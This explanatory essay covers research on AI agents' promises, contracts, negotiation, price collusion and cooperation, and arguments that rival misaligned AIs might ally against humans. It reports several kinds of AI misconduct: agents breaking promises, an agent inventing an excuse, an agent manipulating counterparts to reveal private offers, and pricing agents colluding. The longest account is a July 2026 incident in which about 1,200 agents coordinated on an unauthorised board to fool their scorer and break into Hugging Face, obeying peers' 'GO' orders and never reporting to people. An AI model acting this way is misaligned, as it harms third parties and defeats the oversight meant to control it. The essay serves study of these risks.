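Board games make it hard to tell a lie from a mistake because so much else is going on. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this complexity by giving nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, six short games with known payoffs. Each player publicly announced a move, then privately chose one. There was no penalty for choosing a different move from the one announced, and each game lasted one round.

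The models made a different move from the one they had announced in 56.6 per cent of cases. In games with only two possible moves, they took more than 70 per cent of the opportunities to gain by doing so. A third model examined their written reasoning and found that most models usually broke the promise without mentioning that they were doing so. This looks more like ignoring an announcement than planning a deception, although written reasoning may leave out some of what drives a choice.

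Some of the broken promises harmed no one. In one of the games, the whole group suffers unless at least one player volunteers to accept a lower payoff. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can drop out and keep its full payoff without harming the rest. The researchers also assigned the promises, rather than letting the models make their own, so that every model would face the same choices. Shi and colleagues expect that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. That is uncertain, since people often feel less bound by a promise somebody else made in their name.

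Non-binding messages may have more effect when the players expect to meet again. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) had models play nations that exchanged one short, non-binding sentence before each round, in a game with no announced end. It concluded, as its title indicates, that such messages stabilize play. Unlike in the single-round games, a threat to stop cooperating has force here because the players could carry it out in later rounds.

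### Contracts that the agents write

In the gifting game, agents could only choose from a fixed menu of contracts. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues let language models negotiate their own contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026). Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a board of 16 squares and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the neutral corners. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that fails gets nothing.

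The researchers used 80 boards. Both players could reach the goal alone on 20 of them, and neither could on another 20. On the other 40, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed Red's help.

In the main version, players could not swap chips directly. Instead, one player could promise to use its own chips later to let the other step onto a certain colour, in return for the same favour. When the time came, the partner could refuse or might have run out of chips. Once a player had passed the squares where it needed help, it no longer needed its partner and had good reason to keep its chips.

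Contracts added a stage before the first move. The players had up to eight turns of conversation to agree on terms, and the researchers tested three kinds:

- In the coded tile contract, the players settled which squares each would pay for. A separate language model, Qwen3-235B, turned the conversation into a short structured record, and both players had to approve it. The game software then made the payments automatically. A player who could not make a promised payment immediately scored zero.
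- The worded tile contract covered the same kind of promise but left it in the players' own words. Qwen3-235B reread the whole conversation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move.
- In the points contract, each player could promise to pay the other up to 20 points if it reached the goal itself. The software transferred the points at the end.

Six models took part: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each played against a copy of itself, under instructions to pursue its own score. The averages over all six models and all boards were:

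| | Both players reached the goal | Share of the best possible joint score | Later promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 60% | 77% | 32% |
| Coded tile contract | 79% | 89% | 29% |
| Worded tile contract | 57% | 75% | 33% |
| Points contract | 62% | 78% | 30% |

The last column covers only the informal promises that players made outside any contract. Contracts hardly changed how often players broke these promises. The coded contract made the important payments certain, and it helped mainly because players relied less on informal promises, making 38 per cent fewer of them.

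Results differed widely between models. Without contracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent of its promises and the smaller Qwen3 model broke 94 per cent. With the coded contract, both copies of that Qwen3 model finished in 68 per cent of games, up from 26 per cent. The contract made almost no difference to the two Llama models, which already did fairly well. In another version, where players swapped chips on the spot and nobody had to trust a later promise, the coded contract raised the average for all models only from 65 to 71 per cent. The theory of commitment predicts this small gain, because a contract helps most when one side must act first.

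Poor enforcement does not explain the worded contract's failure. In the version with immediate swaps, the researchers found only three errors among 1,155 moves that the judging model approved. On the boards where each player needed the other, the two tile contracts covered about the same number of squares, slightly too few to reach the goal. Players with the coded contract made further deals to fill the gap, while those with the worded one made fewer, often citing their existing contract as a reason not to trade. Both players reached the goal in 46 per cent of the worded-contract games on these boards, compared with 61 per cent without a contract.

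When only Blue needed help, the coded contract raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to Red's. Red could have asked for points in return. If Blue lacks a single red chip and Red already has a shortest route of its own, Red loses 5 points by giving up the chip, and Blue scores 75 instead of nothing. Under the points contract, any transfer to Red of more than 5 points, up to the limit of 20, would therefore leave both better off. Yet without contracts, no model got both players above what they could have scored alone on any board where only Blue needed help, and even the points contract did so on only 10 per cent of these boards. The agents missed deals even when a wide range of terms would have benefited both players, and better enforcement would not fix that.

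In a test with GPT-4.1, Red bargained harder when both players could see each other's position and chips. Under the points contract, Red was due a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when the players could not see this information. Openness can therefore make an agreement less equal, because the stronger side can see how much the weaker one needs the deal.

### Players stronger than the referee

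The contracts in these experiments worked because the game software enforced them, and no player could alter the software. An AI far more capable than people might attack the machine that enforces its contracts, or move its assets beyond that machine's reach, but the games' fixed rules exclude such moves. The experiments show that agents will use a reliable enforcer when somebody provides one, and that even fairly weak language models can draft terms for it. They don't show whether powerful AIs would have an enforcer they could not overrule.

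The stakes are artificial too. A language model that loses a board game loses no computing power and faces no threat to its goals, so it could break promises more or less often than it would in a real dispute. Language models are also trained on a great deal of human writing about alliances, including writing that treats betrayal as part of the fun of Diplomacy, so a model that betrays its ally on the board may be imitating a human player. The gifting agents weren't trained on any text, so imitation can't explain their failure to cooperate, but they also couldn't reason about an alliance before trying one.

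Greater ability could change the results in either direction. A more capable agent should miss fewer profitable deals than the models in the contracts experiment did, but it should also be better at recognising when betrayal is safe. Wyse and colleagues call for tests with stronger models, pairs of different models and more than two players.

The sanctions in Diplomacy come closest to enforcement without a referee, because the players themselves imposed them. They worked best when most of the seven players were ready to punish a traitor and every betrayal was visible on the board. With only two AI powers, there would be no such majority, and a betrayal that destroyed the victim would leave nobody to punish it.

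## AI agents that bargain for people

The agents in these games played for points. *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models bargain over people's belongings, including a snowboard, a lab-grown ruby, a broken folding bike and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In December 2025, 69 employees of its San Francisco office let the models trade for them for a week.

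Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents met in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software picked one agent at a time at random, and that agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language and could not go back to the volunteers for advice or approval.

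The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The owners then brought in the goods and exchanged them. When Anthropic asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

A deal between two agents benefits their owners only if each agent has accurate information about what its owner wants, and a short interview doesn't provide all of it. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Another agent, negotiating a day out with a colleague's dog, blamed its slow reply on a house move that it had made up.

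### A stronger agent gets a better price

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and did not tell the employees how they differed. Only one copy led to real exchanges. In that copy and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

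People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the 161 items that sold in more than one copy of the market, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a fifth of the $12 median price. One folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

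The opening price may explain part of the gap. Opus asked $60 for the ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. Some of the gap may also come from Opus finding better trades, since the agents chose which ones to pursue. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* similarly reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2 per cent more in retail price negotiations than they would have with an equally capable agent.

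Fearon's bargaining range has a counterpart in any sale. If a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $30, the range runs from $10 to $30, and the better negotiator moves the price towards the other side's limit. The person with the weaker agent still gains something, so they may see nothing wrong.

The survey results fit this explanation. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents might not realise they were losing out. The ratings test this only roughly, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average near 4.

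### The effect of instructions

Some employees wanted a tough negotiator, and one told his agent to start with very low bids. Another wanted to seem nice because he would be trading with coworkers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic took this into account, the advantage shrank to around $1, too little to distinguish from chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less.

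The agents could follow instructions about style. At its owner's request, one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. But the employees chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed from the others in ways that also affected prices.

A second Anthropic experiment, published in late September 2026, compared two instructions more directly. According to Clubic, a French technology site, 201 employees in six offices had agents swap books for them. Half the agents were told to be "ruthless", and the other half also had to see that everyone left with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the first.

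Instructing agents to be ruthless rather than considerate hardly affected how well their owners did. On a measure based on Claude's ranking of the books, ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than considerate ones. Agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku, a difference six times as large. The instruction still affected other people, because an agent that accepts a slightly worse book can make a swap possible for somebody who would otherwise get nothing.

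The score measures how well each agent did by Claude's ranking, which may differ from the ranking the owners would have given after reading the books. Both experiments compared short instructions about manner, so they did not test what a carefully prepared negotiating strategy could achieve.

### 180,000 negotiations on one model

A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2025 did test prepared strategies. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). All the agents ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came mainly from the instructions.

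In the preliminary round, the agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final they negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The two contracts covered several issues, so the parties could both gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, as buyer and as seller for example, which produced 180,098 negotiations:

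| | Negotiations | Ended without a deal | Average number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table price | 64,262 | 25% | 7 |
| Chair price | 38,612 | 32% | 10 |
| Employment contract | 38,612 | 31% | 13 |
| Rental contract | 38,612 | 37% | 20 |

Many of these failures lost the agents a lot of points. Two agents that agreed on an employment contract earned about 4,300 points between them, compared with 1,000 if they failed to agree. The agents still missed almost a third of these deals, even though neither side had to worry that the other would break its word.

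Vaccaro and colleagues used another language model to rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests). An agent can have both. Warm agents earned more because they reached agreement more often. In the rental task, where the overall mean was 1,900 points, an agent whose warmth rating was 50 higher on the 100-point scale earned about 226 more points on average. Counting only the talks that ended in a deal, it earned about 90 fewer. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

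MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent instructed to win by "ruthless tactics" without regard for fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much for itself. Another agent did well by behaving like a therapist and using what it learned from listening to improve its own terms. Before each negotiation, the overall winner worked through its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away.

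These findings don't show that adding friendly words to an agent's instructions will improve its results. Participants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in points from one negotiation to the next. In Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly. If people one day depended on much stronger AIs, the AIs would have less reason to be pleasant.

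Participants who entered both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant, on average, after they saw the results of the first. This may partly explain why talks over the chair failed more often than talks over the table, since the two tasks were about equally simple.

Instructions appear to matter far more here than in Anthropic's experiments, partly because of the set-up. The organisers told every agent to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely entirely on its author's advice. Anthropic's agents could use whatever their models had already learned, supplemented only by notes from a brief interview. A capable model may already negotiate well enough that a sentence about style adds little, while a weak model told to ignore what it has learned depends on its instructions.

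### Agents that manipulated the other side

One of the agents that gained the most for itself in the price negotiations manipulated its counterparts into revealing the offers they planned to make, including their final and best offer. If they then proposed anything worse, it pressed them to reconsider. In the lamp example, a buyer that knows the seller will accept $10 can refuse to pay more and so take the entire gain from the sale.

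The manipulated agents gave up private information without their owners' consent and got nothing in return, unlike the two powers that compared secrets on a sealed computer.

The manipulative agent ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left on its counterparts, which counted against it in the overall ranking. In a real market, a bad reputation might also lose an agent later deals, but each negotiation in the competition stood alone. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may resist such tricks better, but the people trying to trick them will also have newer models.

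### Standards for negotiating agents

Companies that sell AI agents are beginning to consider how those agents should treat one another. In October 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic was preparing negotiation standards for its agents. Anthropic declined to comment.

According to The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet that summarised the report, Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while still treating the other side fairly. The company wants to decide how hard an agent should bargain, when it should check with its user and how much it should trust another agent. Possible uses include haggling over prices, getting refunds, settling disputes with customer service and discussing employment contracts.

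When a lawyer negotiates fairly, the same professional rules usually bind the lawyer on the other side. If only Anthropic restrained its agents, its customers might lose out to users of more aggressive ones. The book exchange suggests that this loss could be small, at least when the agents come from one company and none of them cheats. Fair dealing would be riskier against an agent like the manipulative one at MIT, so it matters whether an agent can trust the other side.

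One option under consideration is a document, signed by the user, that sets out what the agent may do. Stanford HAI describes a buyer with a budget of $500 for an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000, whose agent agreed to pay $900. A seller who could read such a document would know that the agent had no right to accept that price. But a seller who saw the $500 limit would also know exactly how much to ask for. The limit might therefore have to stay with a third party, who could confirm that a proposed deal was within it.

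Clubic compares such a document to the mandate in French law, by which one person authorizes another to act in their name. The Civil Code has governed mandates since 1804, and the person acting may not exceed the powers granted. An AI agent is not a person, so the comparison doesn't settle who would pay if the agent exceeded its powers: the user, the company that built the agent, or the other party, who relied on what the agent said.

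Standards of conduct would not close the gap between strong and weak models. OpenAI offers its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, only to subscribers on certain paid plans, according to Clubic. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT study, told the *Financial Times* that agents could help people who could never afford a professional negotiator. She also warned that inequalities could grow if well-off people get the best agents first.

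### Who made sure that the deals held

The agents in Project Deal had no opportunity to cheat after they reached an agreement, because they took no part in the exchange itself. Anthropic had promised the volunteers that the exchanges would go ahead, and it handled the payments. It added each person's sales to their $100 budget, subtracted their purchases and paid out the balance as a gift card, so no buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay. Only the handover depended on the owners, who worked in the same office and would see each other again.

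The MIT competition required even less trust. Its scoring treated an agreement as if both sides had already carried it out, so no landlord had to repair a flat and no tenant had to pay rent.

In business, such deals are legally enforceable. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, as MIT Sloan notes, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* describes the resulting contracts as real and binding. A buyer can sue a supplier that fails to deliver, whether a person or a program negotiated the price. Forecasts of an economy in which agents make bargaining almost free usually assume this legal backing.

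The law is less settled when the agent itself makes a mistake. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf did not yet exist. Courts have long experience with buyers who refuse to pay, but much less with cases where a buyer's agent tricks a seller's agent into revealing the lowest price the seller would accept.

The experiments are good evidence that language models can find deals, including some that their owners would not have had time to look for, but they don't show that the models would keep those deals if they controlled the goods and money themselves. In the board games that Wyse and colleagues designed, language models controlled their own chips and often broke promises that no contract enforced.

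## Cooperation that nobody asked for: pricing programs and the agents of July 2026

The agents at Anthropic and MIT had instructions to make deals. AI systems have also cooperated when nobody asked them to and no contract bound them. Pricing programs for rival sellers have learned to keep prices high. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

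### When undercutting a rival does not pay

Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and each can set a high price or a low one. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if each gets 3 when both prices are high, 1 when both are low and 5 when it alone undercuts. If the game is repeated, a shop can deter undercutting by threatening to respond with the low price in every later round.

Here *d* is the weight that the shop gives to the next round compared with the current one, which is low if the shop is impatient or may soon close. Undercutting brings the shop 5 − 3 = 2 extra today and costs it 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. Whatever the payoffs, weighing the gain against the later losses shows that *d* must be at least

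(undercutting − both high) / (undercutting − both low),

which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

An endless price war also hurts the shop that wages it, and a shorter one can deter a patient rival. For a three-round war to work, *d* must be at least about 0.54, and for a two-round war, at least about 0.62. A one-round war deters only a shop that values tomorrow's profit as much as today's.

The shops don't need to talk to each other, since each can see the other's price. This makes such cooperation hard to regulate, because there may be no agreement for an investigator to find.

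### Programs that learned to punish

The standard demonstration that software can learn this is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Its programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program estimated the long-run profit from each price, given the prices the sellers charged last time. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another at random, and corrected the estimate after each result.

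The simulated market has two sellers with similar products that each cost 1 to make. With demand scaled to a market of 100 units, competition leads to a price of about 1.47 and a profit of 22.3 for each seller. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.7 on each. If one seller charges 1.92 and the other cuts its price to 1.66, the one that cut its price earns 41.2 and the other earns 20.1. The sellers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and high prices can last if *d* is at least (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4.

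The usual measure of collusion is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the programs close. In this market, the competitive profit of 22.3 scores 0 and the monopoly profit of 33.7 scores 1, so two programs that earned 31 each would score about 0.76.

Calvano's programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. A price cut set off a period of punishment, and then the programs gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern when costs or demand differed between sellers, when they changed the number of sellers, and when they added uncertainty.

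Critics doubted this would happen in practice because Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and a competitor can easily exploit the finished program.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models don't need that training, because they already have general knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano's programs had used. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, then wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also a program.

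The researchers compared two versions of the instructions that differed in only a few lines. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Across 21 runs each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first version led to higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, the agents given the first version said that lower prices sell more, so they already knew this, and the difference came from the emphasis in the instructions.

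Fish and colleagues looked for fear of retaliation in the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars and let it choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. When a competitor cut its price, the agents also tended to lower theirs, a response that resembled punishment and faded over several periods.

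This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, since a model's written reasoning may not drive its choice. It doesn't show where the aversion to price wars comes from. The models may have learned it from human writing about business, and Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with high cognitive skills also preferred to keep prices up. The main findings held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when different kinds of agents competed with each other.

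Some evidence also comes from real firms. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang and colleagues, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that estimates demand better.

Keeping prices high is harder when the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. If *n* sellers share a monopoly profit equally, a seller that slightly undercuts the rest gets almost all of it once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the high price is therefore worthwhile only if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Standard learning programs often fall back to competitive prices in such markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents like those of Fish and colleagues can keep prices high even in these markets, but how well they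 do so depends on how their owners deploy them.

Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products. The firms came to specialise in different products without sending each other any messages. The paper also cites work on the danger that platforms and sellers will separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of people's shopping agents.

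### How easily the high prices collapse

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two identical, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, but that differences between the agents weakened this effect. In the formula, an agent that cares only about today's profit has a *d* of zero, so the threat of a later price war cannot restrain it. However, Fish and colleagues found high prices even when different kinds of agents met, so mixing agents may reduce the overcharge without removing it.

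In another experiment from the same paper, the agents received an instruction not to collude, with no explanation of how to avoid it. Prices fell below the competitive level, almost to the cost of production, so the agents seem to have followed the instruction at their owners' expense. Few sellers would give this instruction voluntarily. A regulator could require it, but would also have to check the rest of each seller's instructions, since a few innocent-looking lines were enough to raise prices in the earlier experiment.

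Penalties are another option. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed fine doesn't grow with the size or duration of an overcharge, while damages do. In the two-shop example, high prices bring each shop 2 more per round than low ones. A single fine of 10 cancels only five rounds of that gain. Damages of 2 for every round would cancel all of it, if someone detected the overcharge and could distinguish it from an ordinary rise in prices.

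### Twelve hundred agents that were meant to be alone

The July 2026 incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what happened when some of the agents discovered one another.

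Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. At first they mostly asked for help, but they soon organised large projects to fool the automated scorer into passing them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

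Some agents managed the work of others. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator. During the attack, other coordinators directed agents, which specialised in what they called "lanes".

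To avoid disrupting one another's work, the agents used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO, and named an "owner" for shared resources. Once, a file that several agents depended on disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

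OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example from the attack, when a leading agent asked the others to wait and they did. But nobody could enforce such requests. One agent complained that others had ignored its group's requests to pause. Another gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent.

Agents also had trouble trusting one another, because any agent could post under another's name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check that a message came from the same sender as before. By July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys for this. A signature could show who had given an order but not whether the sender was reliable, and one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

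### Why most of them joined

About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR had AI agents analyse the written reasoning of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among them:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access or credentials that the group could share | 66 |
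| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them therefore expected the attack to help with their shared problem. They were wrong because they believed the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not improve their scores.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them.

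A few agents refused. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Others rejected particular methods. For example, one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. In METR's scan of the records, between three and six agents considered reporting the activity to people outside the group, but none did.

Roughly 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, and refusal explains only a small part of this. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, so at most 53 of them did not. Many of the other absentees had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived too late for it, though neither METR nor OpenAI accounts for all of them.

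METR's figures may not be fully reliable. Its team had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 very long records, so it left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found errors in their analysis and warned that it may have made coordination among the agents in the incident look more impressive than it was.

### Help from agents with nothing to gain

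The theory of repeated games explains the pricing programs fairly well, but it can't explain all of the cooperation in July. An agent that is about to stop running has no later rounds in which others could reward or punish it. Its *d* in the formula is close to zero, so the theory predicts that it will take what it can and give nothing back. Yet the coordinators looked for agents in this position and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances. One agent promised to do this and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, and the first agent's last recorded reasoning suggests that it did.

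Such sacrifices were often small, because many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own tasks by seeing the answer in a way the scorer would not accept. But an agent with a very large budget left also agreed, under pressure, to end its run early for the benefit of the rest. METR noticed hardly any explicit trades, in which one agent helped another on condition that the other helped in return. It also noticed no agents that used the work of others while contributing nothing, although that would have been easy.

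Training explains this better than retaliation does. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. It believes this habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off, and it found that serious cases of unauthorised sharing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them came from one developer and had similar tasks, and one agent's success did not reduce another's.

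Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence about whether AIs with opposed goals could make a deal. The agents were more like colleagues in one company, and none of them had to give up part of a reward. A better test would use agents from different developers and a reward that only some of them could win.

The pricing programs come closer to such a test, because each seller could gain at the other's expense. But their conflict was much milder than a war between AI powers would be. Every price cut was visible, the game went on for hundreds of rounds, and neither seller could put the other out of business.

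The two kinds of cooperation also call for different safeguards. If OpenAI had kept its agents from communicating, they could not have shared their discoveries or assigned one another work. The same measure would not stop pricing programs from cooperating, because they only need to see each other's prices. Instructions matter in both cases. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its ChatGPT customers get.

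## Rival AIs that ally against humans

The agents that attacked Hugging Face lost little by helping one another. AIs with opposed goals would lose more, and some people hope to exploit that. If several AIs are misaligned, each probably disagrees with the others as much as it disagrees with people. People might then set one AI to watch another and reward whichever reports the other first.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin* that this plan would fail against superintelligences, meaning AIs far beyond human ability. In his view, if 20 superintelligences with different utility functions existed alongside humanity, the "natural and obvious equilibrium" would be for them to cooperate with each other but not with people, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Ruthenis (2023) reached the same conclusion in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned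 AGIs Allying Against Humans* and argued that it doesn't depend on AIs reading code.

The argument has three premises. The AIs must gain more by siding with each other than with people, they must be able to recognise this, and they must trust each other enough to act on it.

The more likely the AIs are to win, the more people would have to offer them. Suppose two AIs have a 0.1 chance of seizing 100 units of resources, which they would share equally. If they fail, they get nothing. To an AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, the plot is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, so it would accept any reliable offer above 5. If the chance of success rises to 0.9, the offer must exceed 45. An AI that values resources by their square root would accept anything above half a unit in the first case, but would want more than 40 in the second.

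Rewards from humans therefore work best while AIs are too weak to expect to defeat them. Ruthenis is describing a later period, when humans offer an AI two extra paperclips for good work and another AI offers it a star system.

The second premise seems to hold for a superintelligence that makes long-term plans, but not every capable system has to make them. One reader of Ruthenis's essay pointed out that much software handles a single request and then loses its memory of it. An AI deployed this way might assess a hospital patient's treatment and then a building's stability, without knowing who asked or whether anyone was watching. It would have little opportunity to form an alliance. The agents of July 2026, by contrast, kept working for days and shared a message board.

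### Similar reasoners who choose alike

The third premise, trust, is the hardest to establish. One proposed basis for it is superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners should expect to make the same choice and take this into account when they choose. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term in 1983.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives the example of a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without contacting one another. A player who answers C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and a player who answers D gets $5. They play once, and each cares only about their own money.

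A player gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do. But each player gets $5 if everybody answers D and $38 if everybody answers C.

Now suppose that all 20 are exact copies of one person in identical circumstances. Their answers will match, so each will get either $38 or $5, and C is the better choice. A copy's choice is evidence of what the others will choose, though it doesn't cause them to cooperate. In the same way, a pupil who correctly works out a sum knows what answer every other careful pupil will get.

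The players don't have to be exact copies for C to be the better answer. Suppose that if one player answers C, each of the others answers C with probability *q*, and if that player answers D, each of the others answers C with probability *r*. Answering C is then worth 38*q*, and D is worth 38*r* + 5. C is better if *q* exceeds *r* by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With only three other players, the gap would have to be more than 83 points, and with two, C could never be better.

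This effect can disappear if players learn what the others are likely to choose. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker who predicts the answers almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will answer D. The player's own choice now gives almost no new evidence about the others, so D is better again. If the postal worker tells everyone something similar, nearly everyone answers D and all end up poorer. Players who had firmly committed to C before hearing the prediction would avoid this.

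Superrationality is also controversial. Under causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes, a player should answer D even against copies. Oesterheld finds the arguments against that theory more convincing than those for it, but he doubts that real people's decisions are often similar enough for superrationality to work. He writes that he applies the idea to a vast universe with many distant civilisations because its conditions usually don't hold on Earth.

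Ruthenis expects superintelligences to meet those conditions. For any situation and set of goals, some action is most likely to succeed. Poor reasoners miss it in different ways, so AIs should think more alike as they get better at finding it. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. People would be left out because they don't reason like this and can't predict the AIs.

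Good reasoners should agree about facts, but they may still act differently when their goals and circumstances differ. One AI may have a generous offer from its developer while another faces deletion. Even AIs that are in the same position and choose alike could all inform on one another. Ruthenis replies that AIs who foresaw this would cooperate, because they would see that they all do better that way. But that reply works only if they already accept superrationality. An AI that follows causal decision theory would agree that mutual betrayal is worse for everyone and still betray.

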